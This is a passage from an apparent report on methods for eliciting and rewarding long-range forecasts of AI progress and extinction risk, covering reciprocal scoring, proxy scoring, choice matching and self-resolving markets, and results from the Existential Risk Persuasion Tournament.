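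Estimates of extinction risk raise a different problem, because they are so close to zero that a correction can push them to zero or below. If the mean is 3% and the mean prediction is 6%, minimal pivoting gives 0% and the double correction gives −3%. Rilling replaces impossible values with the nearest possible one, but an estimate of zero would mean that extinction cannot happen, which perhaps no one on the panel believes. Peker's method and Martinie and colleagues' weights avoid this because they always give an estimate within the range of the forecasts. The organisers could also pivot on a log-odds scale, which gives 1.5%, but neither the derivation nor the tests above cover that version. Palley and Soll found that minimal pivoting helped least with coins that nearly always landed on the same side.

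Dates are harder still because a few very late ones can dominate the mean. Palley and Soll show that the formula can hold for skewed quantities if respondents report the mean of what they believe. But AI surveys usually ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, which is a median. Suppose five researchers expect AGI in 5, 8, 12, 25 and 200 years. The mean is 50 years, but respondents who think of a typical colleague when predicting it might say 15, and minimal pivoting would then give 85 years. On a logarithmic scale, the same forecasts average 19 years and the corrected figure is 24. If one researcher answers "never", the mean can't be calculated. Asking for the probability of AGI by a fixed year avoids these problems, although AI Impacts found that this format also leads to later forecasts.

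## Rewarding forecasts that cannot be checked in time

Pivoting and the other corrections work with whatever forecasts people give, so they give nobody a reason to spend a week thinking about 2100. An ordinary scoring rule gives little reason either, because the payment is decades away. Organisers can instead pay people now for matching something observable now, usually other people's forecasts. However, this may lead forecasters to agree with one another without making their forecasts more accurate.

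### How reciprocal scoring works

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes randomly dividing forecasters with strong records into two teams that cannot communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast. When the tournament closes, the organisers pay each forecaster according to how close her prediction was to the other team's median, and publish both medians as forecasts of the event itself.

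Suppose the five members of team B are asked how likely an AI catastrophe is by 2100 and answer 4%, 6%, 10%, 15% and 40%, giving a median of 10%. Each member of team A receives a fixed prize minus $1,000 times the squared difference between their own answer and that median, with both written as decimals. A member who answers 12% loses 40 cents, and one who answers 40% loses $90. They learn how much they lost within days. But team B's members are also predicting team A's median, so nobody's payment depends on whether a catastrophe happens.

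Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, trace the idea to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest. Readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices are closest to the average. To win, a reader ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects others to pick, knowing that they are doing the same. If readers believe a rumour that most of them like dimples, faces with dimples could win even if few readers like them.

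Reciprocal scoring has the same structure, but Karger and Monrad's team hope to improve the result by choosing who takes part. If all the forecasters have excellent records and know that the others do too, each one's natural guess about the others' answers is the most accurate answer they can find themselves.

Their own example shows that this is not guaranteed. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same figure. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Agreeing on any of these figures is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched would lose the prize. Agreeing on 0 also saves them the work. The organisers can't tell a lazy agreement from a careful one, because they don't know the right figure.

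Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by assuming that Anna always does the modelling, that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does, and that the prize is worth the effort. They also assume everyone believes that careful work leads to the same figure. Bob then knows he will lose the prize if he answers 0 or 100 million, so he does the modelling too.

The belief that careful people will converge is doubtful for AI, where well-informed experts have disagreed for years. The example also depends on a prize that requires unanimity. In the actual tournament, the organisers paid by distance from the other team's median, and one conscientious member of a 50-person team hardly moves its median. If her 49 teammates answer 0, the median is 0, and the other team does best by answering 0. That payment rule works only if most forecasters are conscientious and expect one another to be.

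Karger and colleagues therefore suggest requiring members to contribute visibly to their team's discussions and having outside judges rate their written reasoning. They would also keep membership anonymous and use more than two teams, to stop friends on opposite teams from agreeing on a number in advance.

### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about the last day of that month, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. Their final sample was 1,284 people from Prolific, an online marketplace for survey participants, whom they randomly assigned to three groups. People in the Brier group could win $100 for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, and those in the reciprocal group could win $100 for forecasts close to those of a superforecaster panel. Winners in the control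 group were drawn at random.

Respondents gave five points of a probability distribution for each question, from a figure they thought 5% likely to be too high to one they thought 95% likely to be. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower is better. (Even the control group's median is below zero, because a few terrible forecasts raise its mean.)

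| Group | People | Error of middle forecast | Error of full distribution | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring on the middle forecasts, and both clearly beat no scoring. Brier scoring did slightly better on the full distributions (*p* = 0.03).

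Lehmann objects that this was not quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because the groups did not predict each other. The reciprocal group instead predicted a panel of experts who were competing for a prize based on the actual outcomes. A participant who assumes that these experts are trying to be accurate, and are better at it than she is, does best by trying to be accurate too. Participants were told in the instructions, incorrectly, that the superforecasters' scores depended on matching one another, but they were also told that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible.

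The answers support Lehmann's reading. For new cases in India, the superforecasters' median forecast was about 75,000. The reciprocal group's was 122,000, close to the 118,000 from the Brier group, which forecast the cases directly. On eight of the ten questions, the reciprocal group's median was closer to the Brier group's than to that of the panel it was trying to match, and the other two were ties. Participants probably asked themselves what would happen and gave that as their guess about the experts. The method needs people to do this, but it comes more naturally when the target is a panel of proven experts than when it is a rival group with known opinions.

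### Two teams that agreed

In their second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams predict each other's forecasts. In August 2020, about two dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next, and how many would die in 2020 under each of 11 policies and two combinations of them.

Nobody could ever check the policy forecasts, because the country would follow only one course. Ordinary conditional questions would also have been misleading. Governments are more likely to mandate masks when a pandemic is severe, so a forecaster could sensibly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she was sure masks save lives. Karger and colleagues therefore asked forecasters to assume that each policy started immediately and that nothing else changed. Questions about AI laws need the same care, since governments are more likely to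 pass them after an accident.

The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths prevented in 2020 (identical rankings would give 1). The forecasts were also coherent. The panel's separate estimates for a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order added up to about 65,000 lives saved, but it expected the three together to save only 48,000, which makes sense because people who stay at home have less use for masks.

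The panel's forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were too low. Its median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 its median was 110,000, and it gave only a 5% chance to more than 300,000, but the country had already recorded about 317,000 by the end of September. A forecaster who expected 379,000 deaths in 2020 would probably have lost money by reporting that number, because the other team's median was far lower.

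Two teams that follow the same news and study the same epidemiological models will tend to agree whether or not the models are right, so agreement between the teams is weak evidence that their rankings are accurate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that he would not be very impressed even if the rankings had matched the best published study, since forecasters could have found that study and repeated its results. Later research fits some of the rankings, such as the low ones for contact tracing and limits on large gatherings. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the panel ranked above every other single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the stay-at-home order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

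After the tournament, 19 of the forecasters answered an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. All seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information the other team lacked.

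*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* calls scores of this kind a "silver standard" and recommends treating them with caution, as imperfect substitutes for outcomes. It proposes pairing every long-run question with a question about the other team's median forecast, so that forecasters get some feedback within days. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied this approach to AI.

### Evidence that the other team lacks

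The forecasters who reported something other than their beliefs because they had private information were following their incentives. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) study schemes that pay two people more the closer their answers are. They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which both ignore their private evidence and give the best answer based on common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that the other knows, and so on. They also prove that without checking answers against the truth, no payment scheme can guarantee anything better unless the organisers make assumptions about who knows what.

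The milestone example from the discussion of pivoting shows how much private evidence this can lose. Published evidence suggested 14%, private evidence averaged 46%, and honest forecasts averaged 30%. If everyone instead predicts the average honest forecast, their predictions average 22%. If they expect one another to do that, they should predict the average of those predictions, and the average falls to 18%. Each further round of reasoning halves the remaining distance to 14%, the forecast based on published evidence alone.

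Real forecasters rarely reason that far, and they care about the truth as well as the prize. Karger and colleagues include both motives in a model where a forecaster who reports *f* suffers a loss of:

*α*(*f* − *θ*)² + *π*(*f* − *f̄*)²

Here *θ* is the right answer, *f̄* is the average forecast, and *α* and *π* are the weights she puts on truth and on the prize. They conclude that she does best by forecasting honestly. But in their model there is no published evidence, and each forecaster knows only what she found herself, so her best estimate of the truth is also her best estimate of the average. If we restore the published evidence and set *α* and *π* equal, forecasts in the milestone example average 25%, five percentage points below the honest figure.

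One proposed remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they find. Suppose a forecaster discovers a useful article in an obscure language and thinks each member of the other team has a 10% chance of finding it too. If that team has 50 members, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so she can safely use it. With 12 members, about the size of the COVID-19 teams, the chance is 28%.

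Unpublished results from an AI company are much harder to find than an obscure article. If each member of the other team has one chance in a thousand of learning about them, a team of 50 will miss them 95% of the time. An employee bound by a confidentiality agreement could not share them with her own teammates either. Large teams help uncover evidence that anyone could find with enough work, but the main reason to ask insiders is that they have evidence outsiders can't get.

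Waggoner and Chen also show that when people report a median or a most likely outcome instead of a mean, the reasoning can lead them to answers worse than those based on common knowledge alone. Adapting their example, we can imagine a new AI model taking a safety test, with a 40% chance of failing, a 35% chance of passing narrowly and a 25% chance of passing clearly. Amanda learns whether it passed, while Ben learns only whether it passed clearly. They win a prize if they give the same answer to "Did it pass?"

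When Ben doesn't see a clear pass, he thinks failure is slightly more likely than a pass (0.40/0.75 = 53%), so his honest answer is no. When Amanda sees a pass, there is a 58% chance that the pass was narrow, in which case Ben will say no, so she says no too. Ben can predict her answer, so he says no even when he sees a clear pass. Both therefore always say no, although the model passes 60% of the time and both know it has passed when the pass is clear.

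### Scoring against the panel's average

A simpler method, proxy scoring, needs only one panel. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) applies an ordinary scoring rule but replaces the outcome with a stand-in, such as the panel's mean forecast.

Proxy scoring, which here means scoring forecasts against the panel's mean instead of the outcome, removes much of the luck. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 20% while another says 5%. If it doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is 0.04 for the first forecast and 0.0025 for the second, so the worse forecaster scores better four times out of five. If the panel's mean is 20%, the proxy penalties are 0 and 0.0225, and the better forecaster gets the better score immediately. Luck can dominate scores over ten questions, though it evens out over hundreds. This may explain why Witkowski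 and colleagues, using data from a large geopolitical tournament, found proxy scoring competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions.

Rare events are an extreme case, because a person who always answers zero will score better than an honest forecaster almost every time. Lehmann describes a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues in which proxy scoring made forecasts of low-probability events significantly more accurate than no scoring did, and worked about as well as the Brier score. This is encouraging for estimates of AI catastrophe, but the researchers could measure the accuracy of their forecasts, and nobody can yet do that for a catastrophe in 2100.

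Proxy scoring is only as accurate as the panel. If the right figure is 20% and the panel's mean is 5%, it penalises the person who says 20%. Forecasters also still have an incentive to hide unusual opinions, because they score best by reporting what they expect the mean to be. A researcher who believes the figure is 40% but expects a mean of 10% would score best by reporting about 10%. She would report honestly only if she thought that the panel knew better than she did and that its mean was as likely to be above her own estimate as below it. Lehmann writes that Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully guarantee honesty.

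### Tying a distant question to a near one

Choice matching, which Cvitanić, Prelec and two colleagues proposed in 2019, rewards people for accurate forecasts rather than for agreeing. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question that nobody can check and make a forecast that the organisers can check. Part of each person's score comes from her own forecast, and the rest is the average forecast score of the people who chose the same answer. Her answer therefore determines whose forecasts, besides her own, affect her score.

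Suppose a survey asks, "Will AI be able to do nearly every job by 2050?" It also asks for the probability that, by the end of 2027, an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a month. Everyone who believes the answer about 2050 is yes puts the 2027 probability at 60%, and everyone who believes it is no puts it at 30%. In January 2028, each respondent receives $100 minus $100 times a penalty. Half of the penalty is her own Brier penalty, and half is the average Brier penalty of the others who gave the same answer as she did about 2050.

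A researcher who believes yes expects a Brier penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for her own forecast and for those of people who agree with her. For a forecast of 30%, she expects 0.24 + (0.3)² = 0.33. If she says yes, she expects $76. If she says no, half her penalty is based on forecasts she considers poor, so she expects $71.50. The table also shows the results for a researcher who believes no.

| What the researcher believes about 2050 | Expected payment if she says yes | Expected payment if she says no |
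|---|---|---|
| Yes | $76.00 | $71.50 |
| No | $74.50 | $79.00 |

Lying costs either of them $4.50, and they only need to wait until 2028 to be paid. But the incentive depends on a gap between the two camps' near-term forecasts. If one camp gave 50% and the other 48%, lying would cost two cents. The real gap may well be small, since the two camps that Epoch AI compared roughly agreed about 2025.

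Some people will also agree with their own camp about 2050 but with the other camp about 2027. A researcher might expect rapid progress in programming and still think that most jobs will resist automation for decades. If she gives the 2027 question 60%, she expects $71.50 if she honestly answers no about 2050 and $76 if she falsely answers yes. Each camp's forecasting skill also affects the payment. Suppose half the people who say yes to 2050 give the 2027 question 100% and half give it 20%. Their average forecast is still 60%, but someone who thinks the probability is 60% expects their average penalty to be 0.40, so she would rather be scored with the people who say no.

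A study in Warsaw shows how hard it is to find a suitable second question. Lehmann reports that Zawojska and Krawczyk asked residents how much they would pay for new solar panels in the city, and paired this with a question about donating to reforestation. Only 54% of participants thought people who would pay more for panels would also donate more to forests, and 25% expected the opposite. Choice matching raised the amounts people said they would pay, but the researchers had no true figures for comparison, so we don't know whether the answers became more honest. Participants also reported understanding the survey less well.

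The second question can itself be second-order, such as "What percentage of respondents will say yes about 2050?" Karger and colleagues describe choice matching in this form. It lets the organisers pay everyone as soon as the survey closes, but it requires something like the common prior that the Bayesian truth serum assumes.

### Markets that settle themselves

In reciprocal scoring, an insider has little reason to use what she knows, partly because the other team never sees her forecast. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which people forecast one at a time, after seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the organisers close the market with a small fixed probability. If this is 5%, the market lasts for 20 forecasts on average. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns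 money for moving the market towards the final forecast.

If a forecaster changes the market's probability from *q* to *q*′ and the final forecast is *r*, her score is:

*r* log(*q*′/*q*) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *q*′)/(1 − *q*))

Suppose a forecaster raises the market's probability from 20% to 30%. If the market closes at 40%, she scores 0.4 log(0.30/0.20) + 0.6 log(0.70/0.80) = +0.08. If it closes at 20%, she scores −0.03.

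The final forecaster has seen every earlier forecast and, in theory, can infer the evidence behind each one. Because she would then know more than anyone before her, her forecast can stand in for the truth. An employee with unpublished evidence can convey it to later forecasters through her own forecast, so she doesn't need them to find it independently. The design also doesn't reward laziness, since if everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody moves the market and all the scores are zero.

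Scoring forecasters against the market's final forecast tempts them to exaggerate, because they score more when the market ends near certainty and each can influence those who come later. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasts still score best if enough people with independent evidence follow, since their evidence outweighs any attempt to mislead them. The last forecasters have too few successors for this to work, so they receive a flat fee.

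The proof assumes that everyone reasons perfectly, that they all start with the same prior, and that their evidence is independent once we know the right answer. AI researchers probably violate all of these conditions. If 30 of them rely on the same misleading benchmark, the later ones have no evidence to correct the earlier ones, and the market's final probability is the one the benchmark suggested. A sceptic who sees an enthusiast raise the probability to 70% can't tell whether the enthusiast has new evidence or has always been optimistic.

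The experiments that Lehmann reviews tested simpler self-resolving markets, in which traders bet on the closing price. Ahlstrom-Vij had people from Prolific estimate the share of black balls in an urn after seeing some draws. The self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones, but few participants passed the comprehension test on the rules. Many of them may therefore not have known which kind of market they were in. Slamka and colleagues compared three self-resolving designs with an ordinary market, with 78 participants. All three designs did slightly worse than the ordinary market, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance.

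A self-resolving market that closes this month also can't reflect anything people learn later. Astral Codex Ten suggests a chain of markets to solve this. Traders in 2095 would bet on what happens by 2100, traders in 2090 would bet on the 2095 market's price, and so on back to the present. Each trader would wait only five years, and each market would reflect five more years of evidence than the one before.

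This might work for the date of AGI, if somebody keeps the chain of markets going. It would fail for human extinction, because traders in 2095 would price extinction at zero, just as forecasters paid by a scoring rule would. Traders in 2090 would expect that price and so price it at zero too, and so on back to the market open today. Reciprocal scoring, proxy scoring and self-resolving markets avoid this problem only because their payments never depend on whether humanity survives.

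## Deciding whose forecasts to trust

Organisers who can't check forecasts about 2100 still have to decide how much weight to give each forecaster, and the obvious guide is past accuracy. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe how an organiser with plenty of time and money would find good forecasters. The organiser would start with thousands of people, ask them at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the most accurate 2%. The Good Judgment Project, the research tournament that produced the first superforecasters, selected them in roughly this way.

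Organisers of AI researcher surveys can rarely recruit thousands of respondents or spend nine months on the work. Second-order questions offer a faster way to test whose forecasts to trust. Organisers could give more weight to the respondents who best predicted everyone else's forecasts, but this makes sense only if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events.

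### Agreeing with others and knowing what they think

Intersubjective accuracy measures how well a forecaster predicts other people's forecasts, whatever she believes herself. It is easy to confuse with another measure of skill, how close her own forecast is to the consensus.

| Forecaster | Own forecast | Prediction of the median | Close to the consensus? | Predicts others well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
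| Ines | 3% | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Joan | 3% | 15% | Yes | No |
| Kate | 20% | 3% | No | Yes |
| Lena | 20% | 15% | No | No |

Kate disagrees with nearly everyone and knows it, while Joan agrees with the typical panelist but wrongly thinks she is unusual. An organiser will favour Joan if they weight people by closeness to the consensus, and Kate if they weight by intersubjective accuracy.

Most of the evidence is about closeness to the consensus, which organisers can measure without asking a second question. In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho asked people recruited online to forecast 11 events, including the US presidential election of 2020 and the price of Bitcoin. There were five rounds, three weeks apart, and 175 people took part in all of them. The researchers scored each person against the crowd's forecast, as in proxy scoring, and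 later against what happened. The two scores correlated at 0.66.

That figure compares two scores for the same forecasts. To see whether the measure predicts accuracy on new questions, the researchers divided the 11 events into a group of five and a group of six in all 462 possible ways, and correlated closeness to the consensus on one group with accuracy on the other. The average correlation was about 0.43, nearly as high as when they used accuracy on the first group instead of closeness. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.43 means that, of two people, the one closer to the consensus will be more accurate about 64% of the time. In Witkowski and colleagues' tournament data, the figure was 65% when closeness was measured on 30 questions.

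Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 such correlations from 16 papers. The table shows some of them, with signs changed where needed so that a higher number always means a better guide to accuracy. The first row excludes prediction markets.

| What the organisers know about a forecaster | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.30 to 0.75 |
| Closeness to the consensus, same questions | 0.66 |
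| Closeness to the consensus, other questions | 0.43 to 0.44 |
| Habit of revising forecasts in small steps, other questions | 0.45 |
| Score on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| Score on a test of political knowledge | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Scientific publications and citations (h-index) | 0 to 0.15 |

Knowledge of the subject is a surprisingly weak guide to whose forecasts to trust. Past accuracy is usually the best guide, and it seems to carry over to somewhat longer horizons. In Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on long-term ones. But even the long-term questions had resolved by 2005, when Tetlock published the study.

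Himmelstein and colleagues found that how close forecasters were to the consensus separated poor performers from the rest better than it separated good from very good. Selecting people by this measure did not make the crowd's average more accurate, but a single forecaster chosen this way did about as well as the average of a much larger random group, because she was less likely to make a huge mistake.

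Atanasov and Himmelstein left out results from methods that need a second answer from each forecaster, so none of these correlations involves intersubjective accuracy. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar mentions evidence that people who predict others well also do better on short-range questions, but says nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones.

Some of that link may come from closeness to the consensus. A forecaster who assumes that everyone agrees with her will predict the median well if her own forecast is near it. To test whether understanding other people is a skill in itself, organisers would have to compare people like Kate and Lena, who hold the same opinion but differ in how well they know everyone else's.

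### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to use intersubjective accuracy on questions about AI was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other risks. (Hadshar's post gives these two numbers the other way round, but its own tables include forecasts from 88 superforecasters.)

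Participants answered questions about dates from 2024 to 2100. They first made forecasts on their own, then discussed them in teams and wrote up the main arguments on each side. On questions about years after 2030, each participant also predicted what the superforecasters would say and what the experts would say. The organisers used these predictions for reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for coming close to another group's median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says that bonuses went to participants who both predicted others accurately and wrote persuasive explanations.

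One question was about the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100. Another was about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the table, "AI experts" are participants whose field was AI, and the "best fifth" are the fifth of each group who scored highest at predicting others' answers.

| Group | People | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2050 | AI extinction by 2100 |
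|---|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Best fifth of superforecasters | 16 | 1.82% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 29 or 30 | 12% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Best fifth of AI experts | 5 | 3% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The median AI expert thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, despite rewards for persuasion.

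The format may have been partly to blame. In comments on the announcement, one participant remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous users, hastily written notes, and waits of more than a week for feedback. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. Among the superforecasters, 19% gave up, as did 51% of the experts.

Doubts about when advanced AI would arrive explain part of the superforecasters' low figure. The superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament had given a median of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. When asked to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, they gave 1%. Under the same assumption, the AI experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters had been certain of AGI by 2070, they would still have thought extinction much less likely than the experts did.

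### Why the best predictors gave lower estimates

The best fifth of each group gave much lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than the group as a whole, and the gap between the two groups fell from eightfold to less than threefold. The same pattern appeared for extinction from all causes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the best fifth of superforecasters gave 0.4% and the worst fifth 7%, while the best fifth of experts gave 1.1% and the worst fifth 32%. The paper suggests that people who know what others will say plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best, and that people who understand both sides end up less worried.

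Hadshar points out a problem with this interpretation. Superforecasters scored better than experts at predicting others only because they were better at predicting superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may already know one another's opinions.

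This cannot be the whole explanation, because high scorers gave lower estimates within each group too. But a similar advantage may exist inside the expert group. An expert who knows some superforecasters, or thinks as they do, will predict their answers better and will probably also give lower estimates. Scoring everyone only on their predictions of the other group would help, because superforecasters would no longer gain from knowing their friends' opinions. Experts with friends among the superforecasters would still have an advantage.

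The scoring may also favour people with low estimates. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about other people's views, and each assumes that superforecasters and experts agree with her. One puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the other puts it at 10%. The first misses the superforecasters' median by 0.3 percentage points and the experts' by 2.9. The second misses the superforecasters' median by 9.6 points and the experts' by 7. If the penalty is the squared error, as it normally is in reciprocal scoring, the second forecaster's total penalty is about 17 times as large.

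Their errors are about equally bad, though, when measured as ratios. The first forecaster's predictions are too low by factors of 4 and 30, and the second's are too high by factors of 26 and 3. When the medians are close to zero, a forecaster can easily overestimate them by many percentage points but can underestimate them by only a few. If the tournament's organisers measured errors in percentage points, people with low estimates would have tended to score well even without special insight into what others expected.

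The 0.24% figure for the best AI experts is also fragile. There were only five of them, so the median is the third-highest forecast, which came from one person.

A later project casts doubt on whether understanding the other side makes people less worried. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described it in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute brought together 22 people, roughly half of whom were very worried about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they largely understood one another's arguments by the end, but their estimates hardly converged. If understanding the sceptics' case were enough to lower a person's estimate, the worried group's estimate should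 have fallen.

### People who overestimated how worried others were

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Their own forecasts were particularly extreme on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will show they were wrong.

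The false consensus effect would lead people with high estimates to overestimate others' worry, even if they had no bias about AI. The mistake matters more if a researcher's own estimate rests partly on what she thinks others believe. Suppose she first put the risk at 10%, then raised it to 25% because she thought most AI experts put it at least that high. When she learns that their median is 3%, she loses that reason and should go back to 10% or lower. If she reached 25% by studying the technical arguments alone, she should still reconsider, because 29 informed people disagree with her. But her mistake about their opinions is not evidence that she misread the arguments.

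### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists four results on AI and the probability each group had given to the actual outcome. Three are benchmark scores: MATH (contest mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

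| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt had already scored some of the tournament's benchmark forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in his wider series of comparisons, machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters still expected too little progress.

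This counts in the experts' favour, but it comes from only four results, which are not independent. All four depended on how fast the same few language models improved, so anyone who expected rapid improvement would have done well on all of them.

Experts were also too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Specialists in AI and climate technology apparently both expected faster progress in their own field than outsiders did. In AI, this made the specialists' forecasts more accurate, so their accuracy may be due as much to general optimism about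 their field as to better knowledge of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But typical participants failed to beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so combining forecasts helped much more than choosing between the groups.

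Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions was unrelated to how worried they were about long-run risks from AI or any other threat, with all correlations close to zero. This fits an earlier finding from the tournament that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators.

In its summary of the check, the institute does not report whether people who predicted others' forecasts well also did better on the resolved questions. That comparison would be the most direct test of intersubjective accuracy, and the institute could make it without waiting for more events because it already has both sets of answers.

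We can draw only a rough inference from the other results. People who predicted others well gave lower estimates of risk. If they were also more accurate in the short run, we might expect the most accurate people to have given lower estimates too, but they did not. Suppose skill at predicting others had a correlation of 0.4 with short-run accuracy and −0.4 with estimates of risk. If nothing else linked short-run accuracy to estimates of risk, their correlation would be 0.4 × −0.4 = −0.16. With 169 people, a correlation of that size is only about two standard errors from zero. The near-zero results are therefore mild evidence against the idea that the best predictors of others were less worried because they were better forecasters.

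### How much extra weight they deserve

The best argument for giving more weight to forecasters who are good at predicting others' views is that organisers have little else to go on. Short-run accuracy, the obvious alternative, did not favour either side. A forecaster who badly misjudges what her colleagues think has made a checkable mistake about a subject close to her own, and she may have made similar mistakes about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also found a consistent pattern in the tournament, where the best predictors of others' views gave lower estimates of risk from every source, not just AI.

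However, the evidence that connects agreement with accuracy comes from questions where the crowd was a good guide, and it was not a good guide on AI progress. For example, the superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance. Scored against their forecast, a participant who gave it 30% would have had a penalty of (0.30 − 0.023)² = 0.08, and someone who agreed with them would have had zero. Scored against the outcome, the penalties would have been (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 for the first participant and (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 for the second. An organiser who weighted people by closeness to the superforecasters would therefore have favoured the worse forecast.

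Intersubjective accuracy avoids this problem in principle, because the participant could have said 30% and still predicted that the superforecasters would say 2%. But people's predictions of others lean towards their own views, so the measure will tend to favour people who agree with the consensus, whether or not the consensus is right.

The measure may also be of little use among people who are already good forecasters. In Himmelstein and colleagues' study, closeness to the consensus mainly identified the worst performers in a sample of the general public. The tournament's participants were all superforecasters or experts, and their accuracy on the resolved questions was similar and far higher than the public's. If intersubjective accuracy works the same way, it would be good for removing careless respondents from a large open survey but poor for ranking 30 AI experts.

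One commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that some top performers in another forecasting contest, including the group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that these were only a few examples, which they might have noticed because they agreed with the higher estimates.

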